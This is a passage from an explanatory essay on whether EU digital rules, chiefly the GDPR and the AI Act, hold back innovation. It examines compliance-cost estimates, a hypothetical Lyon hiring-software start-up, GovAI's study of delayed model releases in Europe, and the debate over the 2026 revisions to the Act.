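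The calculation also leaves out things that could make the damage larger. It omits companies that were never founded because of the GDPR, along with the funding rounds they would have raised later. Losses can build up over time, because founders and investors who sell a successful company often put the proceeds into new ones, and large technology firms buy start-ups. A few giants account for much of the value that venture capital creates, and if the GDPR prevented even one such company, the average number of deals would hardly change. These effects are a reason not to treat 14% as an upper limit, but they have had only eight years to build up, and the gap was already large when they began.

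### Why some rules help

*Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) argues that regulation can increase or reduce innovation, depending on how lawmakers design it and whether it corrects a real market failure. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, with support from Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com and several national regulators. All three companies have to comply with the Digital Markets Act, so it is to Meyers and de Streel's credit that they list it among the laws that could open markets to new firms. They also advise scepticism when large incumbents call for deregulation and smaller firms oppose it.

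Their best example of a rule that worked is GSM, the mobile phone standard that Europe developed in the 1980s in close cooperation with Nokia and Ericsson. Manufacturers and network operators are reluctant to invest until they know which standard will win. The EU removed that uncertainty by making GSM mandatory, while the United States let several standards compete. Nokia and Ericsson could then build for a whole continent, and in the 1990s they became world leaders in network equipment. The rule solved a specific coordination problem, and European companies were already positioned to profit from it.

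EU lawmakers hoped that the GDPR would do something similar for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let firms use data while revealing less about the people in it. Many other countries copied the GDPR, but the leading suppliers of these technologies turned out to be American. Meyers and de Streel attribute this largely to the greater supply of risk capital in the United States and to labour laws there that make it cheaper to abandon a failed project. These causes are similar to Bradford's. Companies outside the EU may therefore be better placed to serve a market that EU rules create.

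The paper is less careful about venture capital. It states that the GDPR "has been deemed responsible" for the EU having less venture capital than the United States, and cites Jia, Jin and Wagman's study. But the EU was already far behind before the GDPR applied.

Bruegel also calls regulation only one possible contributor to Europe's problems, "and probably not the most important". It says the main reason Europe lacks large digital companies is probably that countries apply EU rules, including the GDPR, inconsistently.

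The think tank objects to Draghi's use of the estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20%. The law makes data more expensive on purpose, so simplifying it could not raise European data use to American levels without weakening privacy protection. This is a fair criticism of politicians who promise both. Bruegel found that none of the official impact assessments for 14 major digital proposals since 2019 mentioned that the proposal might reduce growth. But the added cost slows companies down just as much whether lawmakers intended it or overlooked it. Someone who thinks privacy justifies that cost can still agree with the critics that European firms bear it.

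## Does the GDPR's record carry over to the AI Act?

Most firms that must comply with the GDPR will never face the AI Act's heaviest duties. A bakery that takes orders online must follow the GDPR because it holds customers' names and addresses, but it can use AI to predict how much bread to bake with almost no obligations under the AI Act. The Commission expected only 5–15% of AI systems to count as high-risk, according to *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a commentary from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The AI Act will therefore probably hurt fewer companies than the GDPR did, though it could do more harm to some of those it affects.

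### The four mechanisms

Fixed compliance costs work the same way under both laws, but the AI Act concentrates them. A company with a high-risk product needs a documented quality system even if it has only one customer. For general-purpose models, the most expensive duties fall mostly on large developers. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, explain that these duties apply automatically once a developer trains a model with more than 10^25 computing operations, which only a few have done. Smaller developers who release a model as free open-source software need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. This protects most start-ups, but not a European company that wants to compete with the leading American labs.

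Legal uncertainty is a problem under both laws. The AI Act sets general goals, such as accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to turn them into detailed specifications. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, so a late standard leaves firms unsure how to meet the Act's requirements. *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted about 35 planned standards and estimated that a firm needs 6–12 months to implement one. Most were due in late 2025 or early 2026, only months before the original deadline of August 2026. The article called for at least 12 more months. The EU has since granted 16 for the listed high-risk areas, but the extension will help only if the standards are ready well before the new deadline.

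The two laws differ most in how they treat data. The GDPR restricts the collection and use of personal data, while the AI Act mostly requires developers to check and describe the data they use and to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. An AI company that struggles to assemble training data in Europe is therefore more likely to have a problem with the GDPR, which repealing the AI Act would not solve.

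Enforcement should be more consistent for general-purpose models than it has been under the GDPR, because a single body, the Commission's AI Office, supervises their providers. But a start-up selling a high-risk product in several countries would still deal with national authorities, which could again interpret the same law differently.

### A small firm selling hiring software

A hypothetical ten-person company in Lyon has one product, which ranks job applications. Applicants' CVs are personal data, so the company has had to comply with the GDPR since its first customer. Hiring is one of the AI Act's listed high-risk areas, so the company will also have to meet the duties for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027.

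A company that sells software for ranking job applicants will need to check whether its training data represents the people who apply, test the software's accuracy, keep logs and technical documents, and let recruiters override the ranking. Article 17 of the AI Act also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, development, compliance and later changes to the product. Before selling the software, the company must assess whether it conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. Afterwards, the company must monitor how the software performs and repeat the assessment if it changes the product substantially.

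The most detailed cost estimates come from a study that the Commission paid for. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, assumed a product that cost €170,000 to develop and estimated how long each task would take:

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
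| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost, which a small company could probably afford. The quality management system is much more expensive. Renda and colleagues estimate that it costs €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, so the Lyon company might spend more on it than on developing its product. A competitor with twenty high-risk products could use one system for all of them, at a set-up cost of roughly €10,000–17,000 per product. The competitor may also already have a suitable system.

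These figures exclude outside lawyers and consultants, and they are based on the Commission's proposal rather than the final law, which lets small providers scale the system to their size. Even half the estimated cost would be a serious expense for a company of ten people. The company might instead drop the ranking feature and sell software that schedules interviews, which is not high-risk. Its compliance costs would then be low, but the EU would have one fewer company working on the harder product.

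An American company selling ranking software to employers in Paris would have the same duties. As with the GDPR, its advantage is that it can grow at home first.

### Access to American models

The best evidence on how EU rules have affected AI so far is about when American models reach Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the United States or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

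Those percentages amount to roughly 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. The dataset contains 68 cases, so a model apparently counts twice if both markets had to wait for it. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. Another nine cases had causes such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for European languages.

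The UK is a useful comparison because it kept a data protection law much like the GDPR after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, the EU could shorten many delays by telling companies sooner what the law allows, without weakening it.

Few of the delays kept Europeans from the best model available. The main exception was Claude 3 Opus, the highest-ranked model at the time, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late. Developers in the EU could still build on the model through Anthropic's API, which opened there on the same day as in the United States.

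Delays have also become rarer, and GovAI found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have become better at compliance, and regulators have clarified some of the rules. American venture investment in Europe also partly recovered after an initial fall, so some of the GDPR's cost seems to come from the time firms and authorities take to work out what the law means. By 2026, US export controls had also become a barrier, leading Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now limit European access more than regulation does.

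GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. This is only weak evidence that the Act is harmless, because its rules for general-purpose models covered just ten months of the dataset, and the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, after the data ends. Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

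The researchers also had to infer the causes from public sources. A company that wants looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a product that wasn't ready, and Meta, the company with the most delays, often criticizes EU technology law. John Lidiard, a co-author of the study, was still fairly confident. He told Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, that European regulation, "primarily the GDPR", had sometimes led companies to delay or withhold models.

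All four companies are American, so the study measures how long Europeans waited for foreign models, not whether the rules held back European developers. A delay can hurt a Berlin start-up that wants to build on the model, but it might help Mistral, the French AI company, by keeping a competitor out of its home market for a few weeks. GovAI counted releases, so it would have missed any model that a European lab gave up on because of the GDPR.

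### Forecasts of the AI Act's cost

In the best-known forecast, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), Mueller predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, which Tech Monitor describes as a pro-industry think tank.

The €31 billion figure is based on the 17% from Renda and colleagues' study. CEPS, which led that study, replied that Mueller had probably multiplied 17% by the highest estimate of all European AI investment from 2021 to 2025. But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. The 17% also applies only to a company that does none of the required work already, although most developers test their software for accuracy whether or not the law requires it.

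Correcting for both points lowers the estimate from €31 billion to about €2 billion over five years. A tenth of €31 billion is €3.1 billion, and applying Renda and colleagues' 36% reduction for work that companies would do anyway, and for learning over time, leaves about €2 billion. The forecast that investment will fall by almost 20% is also hard to believe if the main duties don't apply to 90% of AI systems.

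CEPS was defending its own work, and some of its objections are weaker than others. It called Mueller's figure of up to €400,000 for a small business too high, but setting up a quality system for €330,000 and running it for €71,400 comes to just over that amount. Mueller's figure is therefore a fair upper limit for the first year of a company that starts without such a system. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, separately criticised Mueller for treating the Commission's assessment and the supporting study as one source, although the Commission left out some of the study's costs.

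The 10% assumption is uncertain too. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), published by Hub France IA, an association of French AI companies, covered more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, in *EU AI Act*), the survey suggested that at least 33% of AI systems could be high-risk. At 33%, the corrected cost would be about €6.5 billion instead of €2 billion. That share may be too high, because start-ups that worry about a law may overestimate how much of it applies to them, and the final text exempts some systems in the listed areas that pose little risk. Nobody will know the true share until companies have to classify their products.

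The old number still appears in the headline of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, although the article itself cites an estimate of €3.3 billion a year from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE. The same group estimates that EU cybersecurity rules cost €60.2 billion a year, about 18 times as much. So even by an industry estimate, the AI Act is far from the most expensive digital law.

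The 2021 forecasts also predate the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU added during the negotiations. Estimates of compliance costs cover only the companies that pay those costs, so they leave out companies that investors decline to fund.

### Evidence since the proposal

On 30 June 2025, dozens of founders and investors published an open letter that called the AI Act a "rushed ticking time bomb" and asked the EU to halt enforcement, according to Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025). Because the signatories chose to sign, we can't tell from the letter how common their view is.

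Few developers on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, mention the Act, and nothing there resembles the wave of cookie banners that followed the GDPR. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than four million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million change records, and found only about 1,570 relevant mentions up to September 2026. Most of the mentions on description pages dealt with who was responsible for complying rather than how to comply. Perhaps the Act affects few of these developers, or many don't know that it affects them.

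Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, tried to measure the AI Act's effect on innovation by comparing patent applications before and after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Applications for core AI technologies in 2021 were 98% above their 2016–20 average in the EU and 79% above it in the United States. They conclude that the Act did not suppress innovation. But they have only one year of data after the proposal, and many of the inventions that companies applied to patent in 2021 must have been under way before it. They also compared the EU with a "synthetic EU", a weighted mix of the United States, the UK, South Korea and Switzerland that had followed a similar path before the proposal. The real EU did slightly better afterwards, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

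Tomić and Dragičević found a less favourable result for the GDPR than for the AI Act. EU patents in privacy technology grew by 23% after the GDPR, compared with 47% in the United States. They suggest that the AI Act did better because the EU paired it with subsidies, such as the €43 billion Chips Act. If that is right, a good result for European AI patents would partly reflect public money rather than the design of the law.

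In *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, Graham and Nur Akcan (2026) looked at AI in healthcare over six years and found no sustained, statistically significant change in device approvals or patent filings after the EU announced the Act. But makers of medical devices already faced strict product rules, so they may have had less to fear from a new law than the company in Lyon.

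Data on new companies look worse for the Act. In the Crunchbase database, the number of AI start-ups founded in the EU fell relative to the number founded in the United States after April 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act. But the data run to 2023, so an American AI boom after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could have produced much of the difference.

All of this research tests reactions to a proposal. No causal study has yet measured how the high-risk duties affect companies that have to follow them.

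Investment figures cannot settle the question either. AI has recently attracted nearly half of the world's venture capital, according to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), but the EU does not seem to have shared fully in the boom. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that investment in the EU had still not risen above its 2021 level in 2025. Critics can fairly cite this, but 2021 was a record year for venture capital, and Europe has few large funds, which matters more when a single AI company may need billions. A few enormous deals also made up about 73% of the value of AI investment worldwide, so yearly totals are a poor guide to whether a typical start-up can raise money.

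### The dispute over the revisions

The EU's changes to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026. Some critics call them cosmetic because they mainly postpone the high-risk duties. The amended Article 17 still requires a quality management system, so the Lyon company's largest expense has moved to a later year. The Parliament Magazine's article had asked for a postponement, but postponing does not address its broader complaint that adding a whole new legal framework is "heavy-handed" when many AI products already have to meet safety rules.

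The delay reduces uncertainty if the standards arrive, but it also postponed some help for small firms. According to *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from applying the Act, national governments now have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under an authority's supervision. The Lyon company could therefore have only four months to use one before its duties begin.

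Defenders of the Act worry about the people it is meant to protect. A job applicant rejected by faulty software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's safeguards. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, argues that the absence of strong rules "is not a pro-innovation position", because market forces alone will not make AI trustworthy, but it accepts that badly designed rules can burden small companies.

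In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the Spanish research foundation Funcas sees advantages in delaying the AI Act but fears that a delay would weaken the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. If other countries copied the Act, foreign start-ups would face similar costs at home and European ones would lose less ground. The academic article *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* argues that it is too soon to tell whether other countries will do so, but that the Act will probably have less influence abroad than the theory predicts. Funcas also thinks that the Act could reduce Europe's dependence on American technology if the EU reformed its capital markets as well. Under the GDPR, however, American suppliers came to lead in privacy technology, which gives little support for that hope.

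The proposed changes to the GDPR may matter more for AI developers than the changes to the AI Act. The Council wants to let firms rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to train AI on personal data. Developers can already try this, but a regulator may later disagree. A clear rule would address the most common barrier GovAI found.

It would also weaken people's control over their data. Someone who posted family photos ten years ago may never learn that a company has trained a model on them, and removing the photos' influence from a finished model is difficult. Firms outside Europe would benefit too, and Meta could benefit most because it holds far more data about Europeans than any European start-up does.
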